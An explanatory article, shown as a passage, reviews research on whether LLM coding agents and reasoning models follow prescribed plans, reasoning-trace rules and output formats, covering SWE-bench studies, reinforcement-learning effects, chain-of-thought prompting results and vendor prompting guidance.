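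The reordered plan put patching the code before writing the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as it tended to do anyway, and solved 196 issues, against 191 under the standard plan. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first. Its order compliance on solved issues was 0.75, the score for one misplaced phase out of four. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring workflows that work over the prescribed order. Habit would explain it just as well, because Devstral-small uses the same order when it has no plan. Success fell moderately for both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

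If plans work best when they suit the model, one option is to build them from the model's own work. Hayashi, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement*, let an agent attempt an issue, had it condense the attempt into a short plan that noted the attempt's limitations, and then ran it again with the plan in context. With GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, this improved results by 7.2% in relative terms over mini-SWE-agent, a simpler version of SWE-agent. But the plan also contains information about the particular bug, so the gain may come from what the agent learned on its first attempt rather than from having a plan.

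### Does compliance lead to success?

Compliance with the standard plan was significantly higher on solved issues for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) or for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), which had higher compliance on unsolved issues. These correlations don't support Liu and colleagues' broader claim that following the standard plan helps all the agents solve more issues.

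GPT-5 mini's trajectories suggest an explanation. On easy issues, where the report often says enough to locate the bug, it tended to skip reproduction and patch the code directly. On hard issues it followed the plan more closely. Since easy issues are the ones it mostly solves, skipping a step goes with success even if the step is useful. A made-up example with 200 issues shows how far this can distort the comparison:

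| Issues | Solved when following the plan | Solved when skipping reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Following the plan could raise the chance of success by ten percentage points on both easy and hard issues and still look twenty points worse overall. The real figures are compatible with such a benefit or with none, and comparing solved with unsolved issues can't show which is true.

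A positive correlation between compliance and success can also mislead, because failure can cause low compliance. An agent that crashes or gets stuck early never reaches validation, so it scores low on compliance and also leaves the bug unfixed. For example, in the setting without a validation phase, most of DeepSeek-R1's runs ended early in tool-call errors. Its unsolved runs contained on average only 20% of the prescribed phases, against 55% for its solved runs. This gap doesn't show that R1 failed because it neglected the plan.

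The comparison between runs with and without the plan is better evidence, because the researchers changed the prompt themselves and kept the issues the same. It shows that including the standard plan in the prompt helps, but not that models do better because they follow it. The DeepSeek models complied poorly and still benefited a lot, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from something other than compliance.

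### Chance and a harder benchmark

An agent can solve an issue on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt, because the model draws its tokens at random and a different early action leads to different results later. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times to measure this variation. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of 497 issues, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. R1's outcome therefore varied between runs on more than 40% of the issues.

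They then compared the plan settings again on the stable issues only. Compliance was almost the same as before and the main patterns held, but some small effects disappeared. DeepSeek-V3 had solved five more issues under the reordered plan, but on the stable issues its solve rate went from 38.3% to 38%. Of the 34 issues that GPT-5 mini had solved only without a plan, 4 remained. This restriction doesn't remove chance completely, since an agent that solved an issue three times could still fail on the fourth run.

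Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to keep it out of training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models mostly alternated between navigating and patching and didn't reach validation. The drop might mean that models partly know the workflow from SWE-bench Verified, or only that agents have trouble finishing any plan on a hard task. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the new issues are both harder and less familiar.

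The sample is also small. The models solved few of the 266 Python issues, so Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. This selection is reasonable for measuring compliance, but it would favour the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

### Reminders

If agents drift from a plan because a long history follows it, repeating the plan should help. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan in the context every five steps. All four models solved more issues, and the improvement remained on the stable issues. The researchers report that the reminders kept agents from side tasks such as exploring unrelated directories.

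Reminders had a less consistent effect on compliance. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. On the issues that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve, it fell from 0.72 under the standard plan to 0.42. So reminders seem to improve success partly by keeping the agent on the task, whether or not it takes the prescribed steps. Forgetting also can't be the main reason models skip reproduction, because reproduction is the second phase and the agent reaches it while the context is still fairly short.

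A reminder is still a good first thing for a developer to try. It needs only a small change to the loop, and of the changes Liu and colleagues made to the standard setup, only the reminder improved success for every model.

### Plans that models write themselves

The agents in these experiments got their plan from someone else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that models often don't keep to plans of their own. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home that the agent explores through text), and Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites).

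The model first declared one of four planning patterns and wrote a plan of that type:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps.
- A sequential plan can change after each step, depending on the result.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and then into smaller tasks.
- A search plan sets out several competing ways of reaching the goal.

The plan went into the context of an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. A program then matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It counted the structure as kept only if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, though the agent could do other things in between. In one example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to the wrong countertop first but then did everything in order, so its detour doesn't count as a departure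 from the plan.

The table gives the percentage of trajectories that kept the declared structure, by the number of steps in the plan. Some figures for long plans are based on very few trajectories.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
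| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
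| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

Oota and colleagues say in their abstract that 22–45% of trajectories kept the declared structure across three benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where the three models ranged from 42% to 68%. It also leaves out Gemma-4's 12% on SWE-bench Verified, even though that is one of the three benchmarks. Across all twelve pairs of model and benchmark, the range is about 12% to 68%. Oota and colleagues treat WebArena as a special case because its plans are short. But by their own count its plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, much like those on the other benchmarks, so length doesn't explain why agents followed them more often.

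Some of the decline with length comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, since the pⁿ formula applies here too. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web roughly fit the formula. It scored 39% on plans of 4–5 steps, which implies about 81% per step and predicts 26% for 6–7 steps and 15% for 8–10. The measured values were 31% and 10%. Gemma-4's score on ALFWorld fell much faster than the formula predicts. Its result for 4–5 steps implies about 36% for 6–7 steps, but it scored 5%.

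The type of plan probably also matters. Agents seldom followed hierarchical plans, which were mostly longer than sequential ones. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 followed 30.5% of its sequential plans, which averaged five steps, and 4.6% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged nine. These figures can't separate the effect of length from the effect of structure.

The exact percentages are also uncertain because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories often disagreed. They gave the same judgment on only 71% of them, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. It is evidently much harder to judge whether an agent kept to a loosely worded plan than whether it edited a file, which is all that the labels in the bug-fixing study required. The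 downward trend with length is more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

### Enforcing the plan in software

Oota and colleagues also had software enforce the plans, with a separate executor for each planning pattern. The predefined executor gives the model the steps of a fixed list one at a time. The sequential executor runs one step, checks the result and has the model revise the rest of the plan if necessary. The hierarchical executor passes subtasks to separate workers and combines their results. The search executor has the model write up to four candidate plans and tries each one from a fresh start. A language model then chooses the most promising attempt without being told which ones succeeded.

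The table compares success rates, in percent, on two of the benchmarks. The "best pattern" column gives the result from whichever executor did best for that model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Enforced fixed list | Enforced, model picks the pattern | Enforced, best pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
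| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |

A plan in the prompt made little difference in most rows. In the headline results, DeepSeek-V4 rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified when Oota and colleagues replaced the plan in the prompt with the best executor. Bad plans can't explain the weak result from prompting on ALFWorld, because a second model, acting as judge, scored DeepSeek-V4's prompted plans 2.84 out of 3 on average and the search plans 2.53.

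These gains come partly from extra help that most of the executors give the model besides holding it to its plan. Search, for example, gives it several attempts. To test the effect of repeated attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the plain agent three times without a plan and let the same kind of judge pick an attempt. DeepSeek-V4 reached 53% on ALFWorld this way, and 60% if any successful attempt counted, so repeated attempts explain only a small part of its 92%. For Qwen3.6, counting any successful attempt gave 76%, close to the 80% with search. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 reached 41% with three plain attempts and a judge, compared with 44% for a single hierarchical run, which generally needs more calls to the model than one plain run.

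The predefined executor comes closest to testing enforcement alone, since it fixes the order of the steps and never revises the plan. For DeepSeek-V4, it accounts for about 8 of the 44 percentage points gained on ALFWorld and about 1 of the 8 gained on SWE-bench Verified. For Gemma-4, it accounts for most of the gain on both. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 scored 37% with an enforced fixed list and 47% with a plan in the prompt. The models could choose other kinds of plan when the plan was only in the prompt, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the results suggest that strict enforcement helps a weak agent most, while a stronger one gains more from software that lets it change the plan or try several.

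Software that controls the loop doesn't necessarily help either. In Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment, the models got stuck in loops while using a program that enforced the puzzle's rules but didn't specify the next step.

The models were also poor at choosing which pattern to use. When they chose for themselves, they usually did worse than when the best single pattern was applied to every task. Their preferences among the patterns had little to do with the task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled a model's choices at random among the tasks, the expected success rate was about the same. Showing the models worked examples of good choices helped in most cases, most of all for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, which gained about 16 percentage points.

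Enforcing a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent completes it. The executor determines which step comes next, but the model can fail at that step or run out of turns. On ALFWorld, agents with an enforced fixed list completed every step in 54% to 73% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 subtasks. It completed about two of them on average and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of cases. It still solved 44% of the issues with these plans, its best result on that benchmark, almost always without finishing the plan.

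## Prescribing steps to a model trained to reason on its own

Coding agents that departed from a prescribed workflow mostly fell back on one they had learned in training. Reasoning models learn to break a task into steps in this way largely through reinforcement learning.

### How rewards for answers produce a way of working

In this kind of training, a program gives the model a problem with a known answer and draws several attempts at it. It checks each final answer, then adjusts the model's weights so that the text of successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

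Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage, which determines whether training makes the attempt's tokens more or less likely, and how strongly.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pens problem (12 boxes of 8 pens, sold at 3 for £2). Two attempts count lots of three and get £64. The other six round the price of one pen to 67p and get £64.32. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a correct attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including the tokens in the opening step of looking for lots of three. After many similar problems, the model will tend to start that way, even though nobody labelled that step as good.

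The formula doesn't refer to instructions, so if the prompt had told the model to find the price of one pen first, the two attempts that didn't do so would still have earned the reward. Unless developers add a separate reward for following instructions, training strengthens whatever method tends to reach the answer, and the model's later responses start from that habit regardless of the prompt's instructions.

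### What whole tasks teach that single steps don't

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to combine steps by practising each step on its own. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on lists, search trees and other data structures. One copy saw only single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions count from 0. The other saw sequences, such as that insertion followed by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. The reward depended only on the final list, here [2, 5, 4, 3].

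Training on sequences improved both sequences and single operations, while the gains from training on single operations didn't reliably carry over to sequences. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On those tasks, both trained copies of the model were almost perfect on single operations, but the copy trained on single operations fell to near zero on larger whole tasks.

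The copy trained on sequences practised more operations per problem, which may explain part of its lead. That extra practice can't explain its lead on the branching tasks, where the single operations were already easy. The other copy lacked practice in carrying results forward and combining them.

He and colleagues also taught a model a scripted procedure through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The model did well on tasks of the length it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones, more than it did with reinforcement learning.

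Training a model on whole tasks isn't enough if it lacks the component skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote thousands of fictional biographies and asked questions such as what a chief editor's business partner does for a living. Answering requires combining facts the model memorised in training with facts given in the prompt. A small Qwen model trained to imitate worked answers to these questions scored 90% on familiar patterns, but only 18% on questions involving a relation missing from its training questions. Reinforcement learning after this training added almost nothing, but it added a lot when the model had first learned to recall memorised facts and to read facts from the prompt as separate skills.

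*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar result with functions. A model learned f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then helped it compute f(g(x)), a composition it hadn't seen before. A model's existing habits also affect how much it gains from such training, so two models with similar scores can end up working differently, and a plan that suits one may not suit the other.

These experiments suggest how a plan can conflict with training, although none of them put a plan in the prompt. The model has practised whole sequences of steps, from question to answer. A plan could use only steps the model does well and still combine them in a way it has never practised.

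### Rules for the reasoning trace

A model also has to apply the prompt's instructions to its reasoning, and many models seldom do. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with one of six rules for the reasoning trace:

- Reason only in a given language.
- Stay under a word limit.
- End with an exact disclaimer.
- Write in JSON, a structured data format.
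- Use only capital letters.
- Use no commas.

Six open-weight reasoning models followed the rule in 15.6% of traces on average. The best, Qwen3-235B, did so in 25.0%, and no model ever produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. When Kwon and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning in the visible answer and apply the same rules there, average compliance rose to 57.3%, and Qwen3-235B reached 78.7%. Since only the location of the reasoning differed, the models evidently understood most of the rules and could often apply them.

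Even 15.6% probably overstates how often the models followed the instructions. Fourteen of the 52 language prompts asked for English, which a model might use anyway. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that 20% of gpt-oss-120b's ordinary traces would meet them. A model that was unaffected by the instructions, reasoned in English and wrote about as much as gpt-oss-120b would still score roughly 8%.

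DeepSeek-R1 followed the language rule every time, possibly because DeepSeek had rewarded it in training for keeping to one language.

Compliance was lower on harder questions. Across the five question sources, each model's compliance rose with its accuracy (average correlation 0.78). Five data points per model is very few, but the correlation was positive for all six models and stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for trace length.

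When models were told about the violation and allowed to try again, compliance rose by about 17 percentage points, though every model stayed below 45%. Part of that gain came from shorter second traces, which met the word limit more easily. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also reports that models follow instructions about their reasoning less often than instructions about their output.

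Most of these rules are format constraints, and only the closing disclaimer resembles a step in a plan. A model could ignore a ban on commas and still solve a problem in the prescribed order, so ReasonIF provides indirect evidence about whether models follow plans.

### Reasoning training and obedience in the answer

Training for reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions in the visible answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems, each with one to three rules for the answer, such as its language, length or closing words. Of the 23 open models tested, Qwen3-14B followed the rules best, meeting all of them on 50.7% of the problems.

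Fu and colleagues then trained four Qwen models to reason by imitating long traces, by reinforcement learning, or by both. Before training, the general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters followed all the rules on 67 problems. It did so on 33 after imitation and on 44 after reinforcement learning alone. Its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 23.1% after imitation and to 28.4% after reinforcement learning alone. The other three models lost at most nine problems each, which could be chance.

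The large loss was also avoidable. When reinforcement learning included a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model followed all the rules on 61 problems but improved less at maths.

Longer reasoning may be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues gave another small model further reinforcement learning with different limits on the length of its responses:

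| Limit in training | All rules met | Average maths score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

They attribute this to the long trace that separates the rule from the answer. When they repeated the rule at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B met all the rules on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminders that helped coding agents contained a plan for the work itself, whereas a reminder to write in lower case doesn't help with the maths.

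In Fu and colleagues' comparison across models, Qwen3-14B was the most obedient and also among the three most accurate when there were no rules. This doesn't support their view that there is an inherent trade-off between reasoning and obedience. The trade-off appears when researchers push a particular model towards one goal without training it for the other.

### Training models to follow procedures

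If models ignore instructions about their reasoning because training never rewarded following them, then training models to follow them should help. Kwon and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples whose reasoning traces they had rewritten to follow the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More examples and longer training raised compliance to 44% but cut accuracy to 68%. They suspect overfitting, since the training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

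In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got much more compliance with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The model starts a reasoning trace, and an editor (a program or GPT-5) finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction. The editor replaces a few words there, and the model continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the trace complies. Training targets the replacements, which average less than two tokens each, and leaves most of the model's own reasoning alone.

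The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, in percent. "Fixed edits" are based on the original model's mistakes, while "renewed edits" are based on the mistakes it makes as training goes on.

| Test | Untrained | Imitating GPT-5's responses | Reinforcement learning for compliance | Fixed edits | Renewed edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The six ReasonIF rules | 13 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| Procedures not used in training | 2 | 63 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
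| Olympiad maths, no rule given | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance raised it from 13% to 64%, which supports the view that low compliance comes largely from what training rewards. Training Qwen to imitate GPT-5 also raised compliance, but its maths performance fell sharply. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and Qwen's own.

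The second row is the most relevant to plans. One of the three new instructions required the trace to analyse the question, draft an answer, verify it and then give the final answer, in labelled parts. Another required a marked draft answer, and the third required a comparison of two approaches before choosing one. The untrained model followed these instructions 2% of the time. After training with fixed edits on the six simpler rules, it followed them 68% of the time, although the training did not include these procedures. The model could probably already write such traces before this training, and probably learned from the simpler rules to apply instructions to its reasoning.

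Following a procedure doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to draft a response, check it against a rule such as a list of forbidden words, and revise it if necessary. The model never completed this procedure before training with renewed edits, but did so in 92% of responses afterward.

They trained the model to use the procedure on three types of rule. On prompts with a single rule of one of these types, the untrained model met the rule 85% of the time without the procedure. The trained model met it 89% of the time without the procedure and 96% with it. On other types of rule, both models scored 93% without the procedure, and the trained model scored 91% with it.

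The review was the weak point. A prompt can require a review step, but it can't give the model the ability to spot mistakes. The model noticed and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a rule, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about 70 drafts.

### When prescribed reasoning lowers accuracy

In 2022, worked examples in the prompt greatly helped the largest models solve the GSM8K school maths problems, but they hurt performance with some newer models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the maths model Mathstral-7B and the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

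In the simplest condition, the model received only the problem. In another, its response began with "Let's think step by step." The remaining conditions first gave it 1 to 16 solved problems, with solutions from either the dataset or the model. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the conditions with solved problems, it shows the best result across the numbers of examples.

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | The model's own examples |
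| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Dataset examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. The loss for Qwen is less clear. Pushkin and colleagues give 83.4% as its best score with these examples, but their full results include 87.6%, only one point below its score when given the problem alone. Qwen reached 87.6% when a follow-up prompt asked for just the final number. Without that follow-up, a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format. Qwen rarely used that format after seeing a single example, so 96.5% of its answers were invalid and it scored 3%.

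Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show the model how to reason, but they also make it adapt to somebody else's style. Examples the models wrote themselves did little or no harm, which fits this explanation because they show steps without imposing an unfamiliar style.

The brief instruction to think step by step helped all three models, Llama by far the most. In one sample problem, which needed no special knowledge, Llama gave a wrong answer of 16 litres before doing any work. It then calculated the correct answer, 15 litres, but reasoned its way back to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem without being told to and got it right. Prompting for steps seems most useful when a model doesn't already take them.

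These are small models from 2024, tested on one benchmark, and none of them produces the long reasoning traces of current reasoning models. The results show that prescribed reasoning can conflict with what a model has learned, but not how large the effect is in the strongest models.

A medical model did worse even with the brief instruction. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, on 4,183 multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned step by step first.

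Step-by-step prompting made 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct. This net loss of 238 correct answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a question about organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named the condition and its antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse.

Part of the loss may come from the test itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited responses to 256 tokens and marked a response wrong if their program couldn't find an answer letter in it. Step-by-step responses were usually long, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the prompt included three solved examples, step-by-step reasoning instead scored higher than direct answers, 40.8% to 35.7%, though both scores were below the direct score without examples.

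*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that two reasoning models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, consistently wrote worse code when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper suggests that these models already plan internally and that asking for explicit steps interferes with this, but that is a guess because the researchers couldn't observe the internal process.

The prompts in these experiments call for reasoning in general or demonstrate a style of reasoning, so the experiments don't test a specific plan for a specific task. The closest evidence is that coding agents benefited from a standard workflow.

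### When a prescribed method still helps

A prescribed method helps most when it adds something the model's own method lacks. That would explain why the standard workflow helped the DeepSeek coding agents most, and why labelling every digit's place helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with multiplication.

Explicit plans may also help with unfamiliar tasks. The model in He and colleagues' study could carry out single operations but couldn't reliably combine them. An explicit plan might have supplied the missing structure, though they didn't test this. Even with a plan, the model would still have to execute every step correctly.

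House rules are a clearer case, because a model can't learn from training what one organisation requires. Suppose the pen shop's till prices every pen separately at 67p. The takings for 96 pens are then £64.32, and the usual method of counting lots of three gives the wrong total. Rounding the price before multiplying was a mistake in the original problem, but here it is how the shop works, so the user has to tell the model about it.

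A prompt can give the model the information it needs without listing steps. For example, "The till charges 67p for each pen" supplies that information and leaves the method open. The prompt needs to prescribe an order when the order itself matters, as when staff have to check a customer's identity before they open the account. An agent that decides on a refund before making a required check has broken the rule, even if the decision is correct.

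### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends more explicit instructions on how to do a task for its GPT models than for its reasoning models. For early reasoning models such as o3, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes "think step by step" as unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and recommends being very specific about the end goal.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 advises developers to avoid step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters". OpenAI says old prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed the help, but the same detail now adds noise, narrows the model's search and can make answers mechanical.

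One discouraged prompt tells the model to inspect A, then B, then compare every field, then consider all exceptions, and so on. The preferred prompt asks it to resolve a customer's issue and lists what counts as success. That list still includes one rule about order, requiring the model to complete any permitted action before it replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, OpenAI similarly tells ChatGPT users to describe a process "when the process itself matters".

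Only OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* backs its advice with figures. In a sample of internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. OpenAI describes making prompts leaner as removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The figures support shorter prompts, but they don't show the effect of removing only the prescribed steps.

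The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, gives no general rule on process steps. It recommends stating the desired outcome, the decisions that need the user's input, and the project's coding conventions. A sample prompt tells the model to reuse existing code and to add new tests only if the user or the project requires them or existing tests would miss a specific regression. But the standard workflow for coding agents calls for a new test for every bug, so a developer who combines the two should decide which rule takes priority.

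Anthropic prefers general instructions to hand-written plans because Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". It also advises numbering steps when their order matters. The two are compatible as long as the steps describe what must be done and leave the model to decide how to think about it.

The companies differ more on worked examples. For its o-series models, OpenAI recommends trying a prompt without examples first. Anthropic recommends examples that show a problem, the method and the expected answer, and expects them to shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking. Pushkin and colleagues' results support testing a prompt with and without examples, preferably using examples close to the model's own style.

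Anthropic also recommends asking Claude to check its answer against stated criteria, which it says reliably catches errors in coding and maths. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work and can waste time on repeated verification if the prompt includes a checking instruction written for an earlier model.

Some model behaviors can't be changed through the prompt. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. The company recommends lowering the effort setting, which is separate from the prompt and guides how much the model thinks.

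The same applies to procedures that a developer needs to guarantee. For a sequence such as drafting, reviewing and refining, Anthropic suggests a separate call to the model for each step, so the developer can inspect the intermediate results. The untrained Qwen3-32B never completed a nearly identical procedure within a single response. With separate calls, the software ensures that a review takes place, although the model can still miss the error.

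## Requiring a list or another fixed output format

Developers mostly set format constraints, such as the planner rule that the output must be a numbered list, so that another program can read the answer. Their most common choice is JSON, which stores information in named fields. A JSON answer to the original pens problem could look like this:

`{"reasoning": "12 × 8 = 96 pens, 96 ÷ 3 = 32 lots, 32 × £2 = £64", "answer": 64}`

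A schema specifies which fields the output must have. Format constraints like this leave the content open, but they sometimes affect whether the answer is right. Most of the evidence concerns JSON and similar formats, and only a little concerns lists.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can simply ask for the format in the prompt. Like any other instruction, this makes conforming tokens more likely but guarantees nothing. The alternative is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give a formula for this. In the notation used earlier, with G for the grammar that defines the format, it is

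P_G(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎) ∝ P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎) × 1[wᵢ is valid under G]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the output has to be a JSON object, for example, it must start with an opening brace, even if the model was unlikely to choose one.

Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can distort the answer. Suppose the format allows only whole pounds. Without this constraint, the model would answer 67.20 in 50% of cases (after rounding the price of a pen to 70p), 64 in 40% and 67 in 10%. If the software discarded the invalid answers, 64 would make up 80% of the rest. But constrained decoding lets the model start with "67", which it does in 60% of cases, and only then blocks ".20". The model therefore answers 67 in 60% of cases and 64 in 40%.

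Either method could also reduce the amount of reasoning a model writes. If the format leads the model to write less working, it has fewer intermediate results to build on. Field names, brackets and repeated information also use tokens, which leaves fewer for reasoning when the response has a length limit. In the extreme case, the format allows only the answer. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that, with a finite set of possible outputs and no reasoning tokens, a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these problems need only a fixed number of computing stages, however long the input is.

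### The first results, from 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. The team mainly tested small or cheap models, with nine variants of each prompt. The schema had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the GSM8K school maths problems.

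| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

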